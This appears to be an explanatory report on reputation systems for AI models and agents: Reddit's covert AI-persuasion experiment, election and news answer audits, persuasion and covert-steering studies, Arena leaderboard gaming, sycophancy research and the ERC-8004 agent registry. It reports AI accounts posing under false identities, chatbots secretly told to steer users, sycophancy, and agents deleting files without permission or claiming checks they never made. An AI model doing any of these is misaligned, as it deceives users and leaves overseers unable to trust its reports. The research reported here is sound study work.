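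The forum's reputation system therefore rewarded accounts that were lying about who they were. A delta shows only that a user found an argument persuasive, and the users awarding deltas had no way to check the life stories told in the arguments. Of the six cases, this one most clearly shows the risk of using popularity to measure reliability.

According to the researchers, no member of the forum ever raised a concern that AI had written the comments. Reddit itself did better, and within two weeks it had "shadow-banned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from others without telling the accounts' owners (Ho, 2025). The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, and they informed the forum in late April.

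These Reddit comments had been public for months, but visibility alone was not enough for users to catch them. Grok's outbursts were also public, but they were absurd or vile, whereas the Reddit comments were polite, relevant and similar to those around them. Users would have had to question who was posting the comments rather than what they argued.

The moderators complained to the university, which issued the lead researcher a formal warning. The university later said the results would not be published, and Reddit considered legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*. The discovery also hurt honest members. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. Members who can't tell which accounts are real may start to distrust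 all of them.

### Wrong answers that only testers found

A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline from a chatbot may not find out until it is too late to register, and may never learn how many others received the same answer. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's search features. The testers used questions that Google's autocomplete suggests because those are what people type. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

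In a release titled *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, the nonprofit's founder, Gardner (2026), reports that in an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% were inaccurate or outdated on some stated fact. More seriously, 5.9% of all the answers could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. At that rate, if a million people each asked one question about how to vote, about 59,000 would get an answer like this.

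About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic told NPR in November 2026 that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web.

The test did not count complaints, so some voters may have noticed errors and complained. But no voter could have discovered that one product was wrong about three times as often as another, because that requires asking every product the same questions and marking the responses against the same answer key.

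Audits of AI assistants' answers about news have found faults on a larger scale. The best known is a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. It found that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue (EBU, 2025). Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%.

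Google's Gemini accounted for much of the overall figure. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because 72% had a sourcing problem, while every other assistant was below 25% on sourcing, according to the full report by EBU and BBC. The share of answers with significant issues was already falling, from 51% in a BBC study from February 2025 to 37% in the later one, according to ASIS. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but the assistants have changed a lot since then, so the percentages don't reliably describe today's models.

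A more recent test, from August 2026, had more favorable results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. One interviewee said that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic". The result is hard to compare with the EBU's because NPR asked about known falsehoods and scored the answers differently.

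Readers could catch some of these errors by opening the sources, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. Readers can notice a missing source without clicking anything, but they have to open a link to notice that the source doesn't match the answer. As AI answers improve, the remaining errors may become harder to find if people who keep getting good answers stop checking.

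### Can people tell when an AI is feeding them falsehoods?

These incidents don't show whether people miss AI's false claims because they aren't paying attention or because they can't recognise them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It reports four persuasion experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and others, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

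In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The median treatment conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's ratings, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic. The AI figure is the average for the first two experiments, which did not include the canvassers.

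| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The coached debaters had spent about eight hours studying the AI that beat them. They could see its instructions and read what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

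The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

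The total number of those claims predicted how persuasive each kind of persuader was better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants also rated how far they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings correlated at only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so inaccuracy accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in the ratings. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to false claims as to true ones.

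For a reputation mechanism based on users' impressions, this is discouraging but not quite fatal. Averaging many ratings can bring out a weak signal if people's errors are independent. With a correlation of *r* for each rater and *k* raters judging the same source, the average would correlate with the truth at:

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/k)

For *r* = 0.05 and *k* = 1,000, this is about 0.85. But raters' errors are unlikely to be independent, because a chatbot that gives confident, detailed answers probably seems well informed to most people. Asking raters to check a few claims should help more than asking more raters how honest the chatbot seemed.

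The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence, and canvassers with professional fundraising experience increased them by 6.6 pence.

Most of the persuasion wore off. Among people recontacted five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single misleading conversation may therefore do less lasting harm than the first measurement suggests, unless the person acts on it right away, as the patient on warfarin would.

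### How much does unnoticed steering achieve?

In all these experiments, people were paid to discuss a subject with someone who was openly arguing a case. A company trying to steer its users secretly would have to wait for the subject to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this secret steering works. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it for a month to get used to it. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to different versions for eight weeks.

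One version of the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody. It could do so at most once in a conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The researchers chose basic income because many people have no firm opinion on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

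Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to distinguish from zero and about a tenth the size of the open one.

The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. Those who did see it mentioned changed their minds only slightly more, probably because a passing mention is a weak argument. The sentences that named the policy totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

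Political steering of this kind may therefore do little, even if nobody detects it. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms, only about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. But they add that a shift as small as the one they found could still matter in a close election. Their chatbot was also deliberately restrained, and its makers had not trained the underlying models to be more persuasive, as a determined company could.

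The result is less reassuring about subjects that users raise themselves. Before the main experiment, the same researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. Some used a chatbot instructed to present social media favourably, and the rest used a balanced one. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and an effect of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later. People also ask chatbots what to buy, so a chatbot that favoured its advertisers would not have to wait for a relevant subject to come up.

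Users of the covertly steered chatbot were slightly more likely to notice its influence. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased than users of the ordinary version rated theirs. The first difference is equivalent to 13 in 100 users raising their answer by one point while the rest kept theirs the same. The researchers could detect it because they had a control group. Someone using only the steered chatbot would have had no comparison, and a vague sense of bias is also fairly common among users of an ordinary chatbot.

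Noticing persuasion doesn't protect people much. People easily recognised that the chatbot in the open conversation was trying to persuade them, but it still swayed them far more than the covert one did. Users of the covert version were slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it after the study, which a company would see as a drawback. But they trusted it about as much as the control group did, and sent it about as many messages during the eight weeks.

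## Do users' votes reward reliable AI models?

Someone who gets a misleading answer from a chatbot usually has nothing to compare it with. Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, provides a second answer. A visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed AI models side by side, and votes for the left one, the right one, a tie, or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users have submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons. The site's earlier names, Chatbot Arena and LMArena, still appear in much of the research.

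Arena is the closest thing AI models have to an eBay seller rating. Each vote counts towards a named model and the results are public, so one person can warn strangers about a bad experience. But people vote just after reading the answers, before acting on them, and a vote records only which answer they preferred.

### From votes to a score

Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that works out how strong competitors are from who beat whom. Each AI model gets a score, R, and the predicted chance that model A beats model B is:

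P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A should win 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%, of the votes. A 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1 (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026).

A computer calculates the scores that best fit all the votes, so two models can be compared even if users have never voted between them. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time.

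The best models now have very similar scores. In the week ending 6 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking with 1,507 points, and every model in the top ten had at least 1,492, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of that week's rankings. A model with a 15-point lead over another wins about 52% of the votes between them.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 points to every model's score would not change the formula's predictions, so a high score can't show whether the top model is reliable or just less bad than the others.

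Users' standard for voting "both are bad" changes over time, so these votes are not an absolute measure of quality. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it rose even when the same voter judged the same pair again. People had probably become used to better AI. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

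Comparisons therefore seem to be a steadier basis for a reputation than star ratings, which would fall as users' standards rose, even if the model stayed the same. Rising standards also make complaints harder to interpret. Users who said in August 2025 that Claude had got worse were right, but users can make the same complaints about a model that hasn't changed.

### What wins votes

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used 128,317 Arena comparisons made in mid-2024 and mid-2025 to estimate what voters care about. An AI model graded the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. The table shows how often an average voter would choose one answer over another that differed in only one way. The last column converts their estimates into Arena points.

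| Advantage of the first answer | Votes it wins | Equivalent lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7, against 3 | 73% | 175 |
| Accuracy of 10, against 7 | 57% | 50 |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% | 68 |
| Includes a table | 54% | 28 |
| No tentative hedging | 52% | 17 |

Accuracy matters most to voters, but mainly when it is low. They avoid terrible answers but are much less sensitive to the difference between a good answer and a perfect one. Voters may be more sensitive to accuracy than these figures show, because mistakes by the AI grader would hide part of the effect. A second AI grader put 81% of answers in the same accuracy category (low, middling or high) as the first.

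Rare mistakes barely affect a model's score, even when they are serious. Suppose two models give equally good answers, except that one makes a serious mistake (an accuracy of 3) 1% of the time and the other 5%. The estimates imply that a voter would choose a perfect answer over one with such a mistake about 79% of the time. The safer model would then win 50% + (5% − 1%) × (79% − 50%) ≈ 51.2% of votes, which would put its score 8 points ahead. If scores weren't corrected for length, the worse model could make up the difference by writing answers about an eighth of a standard deviation longer.

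Arena tries to remove such effects by adding terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. In simplified form, with length as the only measure of style:

log-odds that A wins = (R_A − R_B)/174 + β × (length of A − length of B)

The computer estimates β, the advantage of extra length, together with the scores. If one of two equally good models wins 60% of votes only because it writes more, β accounts for the extra wins and the two scores stay equal. In May 2026, Arena began using the same method to correct for two other biases in some votes: a preference for the answer on the left, and an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies in the conversation.

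Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also records that in August 2025 the site made the uncorrected formula the default for its search ranking because style had different effects there. That ranking covers models that look things up, so it is especially relevant to AI information sources.

This kind of correction can remove only effects that somebody has measured, and it may remove too much, because longer answers sometimes contain more useful information. Unjustified confidence is harder to correct for. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that tentative hedging made an answer slightly less popular than an equally accurate one without it, so a model that admits its doubts may lose a few votes.

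An average score also hides disagreements between voters. Fradkin and colleagues simulated users with the range of tastes they had estimated, and for 53% of these users, the best of ten models differed from the best one for the average user. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found that different groups of Arena voters often prefer different models. Arena has no equivalent of the bridging algorithm, so a model that delights one group and annoys another can score as well as one that both groups find acceptable.

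### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

In an international survey by Coelho and Hale, people asked what they expected of AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value (cited in Naveed and Fain, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 2026). Experiments suggest that people also like AI to agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than those of a less agreeable model, and trusted the sycophantic model more.

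*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a more direct test. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 500 people chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

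Naveed and Fain compared approval with accuracy. They instructed three versions of GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and left a fourth unmodified. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the objective version was 81.9% accurate, the unmodified version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, while another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one.

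However, participants rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary model, possibly because the ordinary model was already agreeable. On one test, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time. The accuracy scores came from separate tests, so participants were not knowingly rewarding false answers. They seem to have disliked the manner of a model that sticks to its position.

The effect may be weaker on Arena, where many questions don't express an opinion that a model could agree with. Fradkin and colleagues found that a positive tone barely affected votes. Sycophancy is a greater danger when developers train a model on its own users' approval, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o episode.

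### Private tests and unequal access

A company can also improve its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the most popular one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could do this privately on Arena and withdraw scores they didn't like. It reports that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4 and that the one public model entered the ranking in second place.

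Luck alone can make it worthwhile to test many versions of a model. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 11 points. If a company tested 27 equally good versions, the luckiest would be expected to score about 22 points (two standard errors) too high. That is more than the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026.

The study also found that Arena showed closed commercial models to voters more often and removed fewer of them. More appearances give a company more data on what voters ask and like. The Decoder reported that the site had deactivated 205 of 243 models without explanation.

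Arena's operators rejected the study's conclusions in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that every company may test several versions and that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. New votes correct for luck but not for tailoring, because a version designed to please voters will go on pleasing them. Meta had entered such a version in April 2025. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

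*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out Arena's present rules, which still let companies test several versions of a model in private. If a company later releases a version it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that it will release the tested model, and Arena removes the model if the released one is different.

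Arena also shares conversations from private tests with the companies whose models are tested, so companies that test more can learn more. The April version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allowed the site to show new and leading models more often. The current rules no longer mention this, so this source of unequal access may have shrunk.

### Rigged votes and paying customers

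*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) cites several studies that found rankings like Arena's vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, and *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) examines the same weakness. Even without an attack, first place can depend on a handful of votes. Chen and colleagues cite research in which removing them changed the leader.

Arena hides the models' names until people have voted and discards conversations in which a user tries to make a model identify itself. It limits how often a repeated question counts, and since September 2025 it has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Outsiders can check only part of this because Arena publishes its ranking code but only a fraction of its data.

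The site also has a conflict of interest because some of its customers make the models it ranks. Constantin reports that the site sells detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, earning about $100 million a year at its June 2026 rate. None of these studies shows that a payment has changed a ranking.

### Do accuracy tests give the same order?

Experts can build a rival form of reputation by asking every model the same questions and marking the answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to health. Artificial Analysis, the testing company where they work, publishes three measures:

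- Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly.
- The net score, from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right.

Users' votes on Arena only partly match the results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test. Claude Fable 5 had the test's highest net score in August 2026, with 43, and also led Arena's text ranking in early September. Claude Opus 5 came second on the test but was outside Arena's top three. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was second on Arena, although the gaps between the leaders there are so small that their exact order means little.

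Accuracy tests don't rank models in a single order either. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had hallucination rates of only 4%.

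Someone who can check the answers might prefer the model that knows more, but the patient on warfarin would be better off with one that admits when it doesn't know. A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, though, because a model could get one by declining nearly every question. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

Calibration is another part of reliability. When a well-calibrated model reports 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent leading models, but that their confidence scores have not become consistently better at predicting which tasks they will fail. A model that reported 70% confidence on every task and succeeded at 70% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not show users which results to check.

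Any ranking of models is also a weak guide to the accuracy of a single answer. Fradkin and colleagues found that differences between models explained only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest was between answers from the same model.

Arena has begun to measure more than preference. In July 2026 it launched a ranking that also accounts for factual accuracy, and in October it added an Alignment Index based on 90,000 sessions in which AI agents did real work. Arena reports that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't. A user who saw only the finished work could easily vote for an agent that had done either.

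Rankings like these depend on Arena's definitions. Its separate ranking of agents includes a score for how reliably they use a computer's command line. Many models changed rank when Arena redefined that score in October. The score now relies on an AI judge, and Arena's own research found that AI judges pick their own answers 70% more often than people pick those answers.

### Do rankings change what people use?

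A poor ranking hurts a model's maker only if people act on it. None of these studies measured whether a change in a model's ranking affects how many people use it, and there are reasons to expect a weak effect.

Price can be a reason to choose a lower-ranked model. In September 2026, Arena listed Claude Fable 5 at 1,506 points and $40 per million tokens, the pieces of text by which companies charge. GLM-5.3-flash had 1,475 points and cost $0.21 per million tokens. Arena's rating formula predicts that voters would choose the Claude model over GLM 54% of the time, but the Claude model costs about 190 times as much. A business that processes millions of documents could reasonably ignore that difference in rank.

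Most people choose an app rather than a model. Someone who opens ChatGPT gets OpenAI's default model, and switching to a competitor means leaving behind old conversations and familiar habits.

Votes may have more influence on developers, who buy Arena's evaluations and can train on people's preferences. Arena itself used 5 million votes and explicit quality criteria to train an image model that reached second place in its ranking.

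Votes can also be used to choose a model for the user. In February 2026, Arena released Max, a router that uses past votes to predict which model will do best on each question and sends the question to that model. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a router that also took each user's tastes into account. The models it chose won 65% of votes against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular single model in their comparison, but averaged 63 on an index of benchmark scores, compared with 70 for Gemini.

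## Can an AI model or agent carry a lasting reputation?

A public record, such as a model's score on Arena, restrains the people behind a name only if they would lose something by dropping that name for a new one. AI developers often change the system behind a name, and anyone can register a new AI agent for very little money, so a bad record may not do much harm to developers or to people who register agents.

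### The price of starting over

Consider a seller who can cheat once, lose a good name, and come back as a newcomer. Honesty pays if:

g ≤ (δ/(1−δ)) × (h − n)

- g is the gain from cheating once.
- δ is the weight the seller puts on the next period's profit, where this period's profit has a weight of 1.
- h is an established seller's profit per period.
- n is a newcomer's profit per period.

A cheat gives up h − n in every later period. These losses have weights of δ, δ², and so on, which add up to δ/(1−δ), or 9 when δ is 0.9. Suppose cheating brings in 50 and an established seller earns h = 10. Honesty is more profitable if newcomers earn n = 4, because the cheat loses 9 × 6 = 54, but cheating is more profitable if newcomers earn 6, because the loss falls to 9 × 4 = 36. The more newcomers earn, the less a seller loses by cheating.

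The formula also assumes that customers always discover the cheating and that the seller never recovers. If a seller in the first case returned to full profit after ten periods, the loss would be about 35 instead of 54. Profit would have to stay reduced for 25 periods to make honesty worthwhile. If customers discovered only half of all cheating, the expected loss would be 27.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when anyone can change names for free. Strangers meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, but a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But a cheat who can change names freely returns as a stranger and escapes punishment.

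Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by tolerating established players who sometimes cheat them. Established players then protect their names because they don't want to go through this again as newcomers. X's quota for AI note writers, which starts small and grows with an account's record, works a little like this.

These dues apply to honest newcomers too. If newcomers replace a tenth of the players each period, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement gives a much higher average payoff in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

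An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat might keep out honest people with little money. Friedman and Resnick proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers instead. An intermediary would certify only one such name per person in each setting, and encryption would stop even the intermediary from learning who held which name. People could still join under ordinary names, but others would have good reason to distrust them. One person can run thousands of AI agents, so a version for agents would have to certify their operators.

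### What happened to ratings in online markets

eBay's early users could shed a bad record easily. Feedback followed them if they changed their username, but they could register again with a new email address. Friedman and Resnick report that people nevertheless worked hard to collect good comments, and that two early studies linked negative comments to lower selling prices for at least some products. A reputation can evidently matter even when names are cheap, as long as newcomers get worse terms.

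Ratings have since become less informative. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially in five online marketplaces. In one labour market, the share of workers with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the rise in one marketplace's scores to raters applying lower standards. Raters there were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to climb when the feedback became public.

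That paper's explanation is that raters find giving bad feedback unpleasant or stand to lose something by it, and what counts as bad depends on the ratings other sellers get. Once most sellers have five stars, a four-star rating can lose a seller work, so raters hesitate to give one. If nearly everyone has top marks, an established seller's record is worth little more than a newcomer's, and h − n shrinks. People may criticise software more readily, and Arena's voters did become harder to please over time.

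Sellers can also buy good ratings. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, tracked Amazon products whose sellers bought reviews through private Facebook groups. Some of these products already had many reviews and high ratings, according to their overview, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*. Average ratings rose significantly but briefly after the purchases. A temporary change in Amazon's policy allowed the researchers to separate the effect of manipulated ratings on sales from other causes, and they found that it was large.

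In an interview with Nautilus about follow-up work, a researcher explained that sellers have to buy fake reviews from a fairly small pool of people, so their products share an unusual number of reviewers. This clustering made it possible to identify the products with high accuracy. A seller who could use AI to run a different set of reviewers for each product might avoid this clustering.

### What a model's name covers

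An update or new hidden instructions can change the system behind a model's name, as happened with GPT-4o and Grok, whereas an eBay seller is usually the same person from one month to the next.

Suppose volunteers have checked 1,000 of a model's answers and found 20 wrong, an error rate of 2%. The developer then releases an update under the same name that is wrong 6% of the time. After 200 more checks, the record would contain about 32 errors in 1,200 answers, or 2.7%. Few people would notice that the model's error rate had tripled.

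Volunteers could start a new record for every version, but then each record would be short. After 200 checks, a version with a true error rate of 2% could have a measured rate anywhere from 0% to 4%, and the developer might replace it before volunteers had run enough checks to narrow that range. It would make sense to keep one record for each version and another for the company.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include its operator, its model or software version, the tasks it is allowed to do and evidence of its past behaviour. A reader could then see whether a good record belonged to an earlier version. For a chatbot, the identity would also need to show when the hidden instructions changed, even if the company kept their wording secret.

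Products that other companies build on a model complicate this further. The maker of a travel app could build it on a well-known model and secretly instruct the model to favour certain hotels. Users might trust the app because they trust the model, although the model's record doesn't cover those instructions. If users found out, the maker could relaunch the app under another name with the same model and instructions.

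A large developer can't start over so easily. OpenAI would lose most of its name's value if it had to win back a billion users as an unknown company, so its n is close to zero. With the numbers used earlier (g = 50, δ = 0.9, h = 10), a seller with n = 0 would lose 90 by cheating. Honesty would then be more profitable if customers discovered at least 56% of cheating, compared with 93% when n is 4.

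A valuable brand therefore gives some protection against failures that people are likely to notice. It protects much less against a chatbot that quietly favours its advertisers, because customers may never find out. The formula also depends on customers leaving when they find out, which they may not do because switching chatbots is a nuisance.

### A public registry of agents

AI agents have begun to buy services such as data and computing from each other, often from sellers that neither they nor their owners have dealt with before. ERC-8004 is a technical standard meant to help them decide whom to trust. It runs on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together, so no single company can delete an entry. The standard defines three registries:

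- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services.
- The Reputation Registry records scores from clients.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by doing the job again.

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) described uses ranging from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis, with stronger checks where more was at stake. It required an agent to authorise clients before they could leave feedback. The version that went live on 29 January 2026 accepts a score from any account except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. Owners can no longer prevent critics from leaving feedback, but people who have never used the agent can now rate it.

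An agent's identity can also be sold. The standard began on the Ethereum blockchain, and the text Ethereum published makes each identity a token that its owner can transfer. The owner can also change the file linked to the token. Someone could therefore buy an agent with a good record and run different software under the same identity.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and score on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

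| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting one score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
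| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents were placeholders. Only 76 reviewers supplied all the feedback on BNB Smart Chain, an average of 387 records each.

Reviewers don't have to supply evidence of a transaction, so a reviewer who supplies none may still have used the agent. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for payments on Base and found that 93.8% of reviewers there had never sent a payment of the type that agents commonly use to buy services. Some may have used free services or paid another way, but most of this feedback probably didn't come from real customers.

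The scores are also hard to compare because the standard sets no common scale. Some reviewers on Ethereum rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100, under the same label. Still others used the score field to record an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function takes a plain average, so one extreme score can outweigh all the others. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single additional score of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

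Limiting scores to a maximum of 100 would stop that trick but not a more ordinary one. To raise an average from m to a threshold t, an attacker needs this many perfect scores, rounded up, where k is the number of existing ratings:

k × (t − m) / (100 − t)

An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs one perfect score to reach 90 (2 × 5 / 10 = 1). Among the ratings that seemed to use a 100-point scale, one perfect score was also enough for the median agent on each blockchain. On Base, that score would cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent in the payment data had received $0.70.

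To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced the account that had first sent each reviewer money, and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. Shared funding suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since one organisation might fund several honest reviewers. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks automated. Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, the flagged reviews had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

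The standard's designers did not intend the raw average to be used as a final judgment. They warn in the specification that fake accounts can distort the average, and they leave filtering to outside services, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems needed for this did not yet exist. The Validation Registry was not in use on these blockchains either. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also left out the registry because it held too little data. The study did not test whether anyone had lost money by trusting a manipulated score.

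Registrations have continued to grow. Zhang, Luo and Kate report in *AgentValve* (2026) that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 agent identities by October.

### When a good record makes cheating more tempting

Even if ratings are honest, an agent might still cheat. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that a better reputation brings in more business, which gives an agent's operator more to lose by cheating but also more money to steal. They modelled an operator who can either keep earning fees or take customers' money once and start again under a new identity.

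In a simplified case, suppose an agent handles $100 of customers' money per period. The operator earns a 6% fee and could steal 70% of the money. If the operator values each period's income at 0.9 times the previous period's, the fees are worth $6 / (1 − 0.9) = $60, while stealing brings in $70. But if starting over costs $50 and the new identity earns nothing, stealing nets only $20, which is less than the fees, so the operator stays honest.

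Suppose this good record attracts ten times as much business. The fees are now worth $600 and the theft $700, but starting over still costs $50. Stealing therefore nets $650, more than the $600 in fees, so a clean record on small jobs doesn't show that an agent is safe with large ones. If the operator were more patient and gave the next period a weight of 0.95, the fees would be worth $1,200, and a growing reputation would strengthen the case for honesty.

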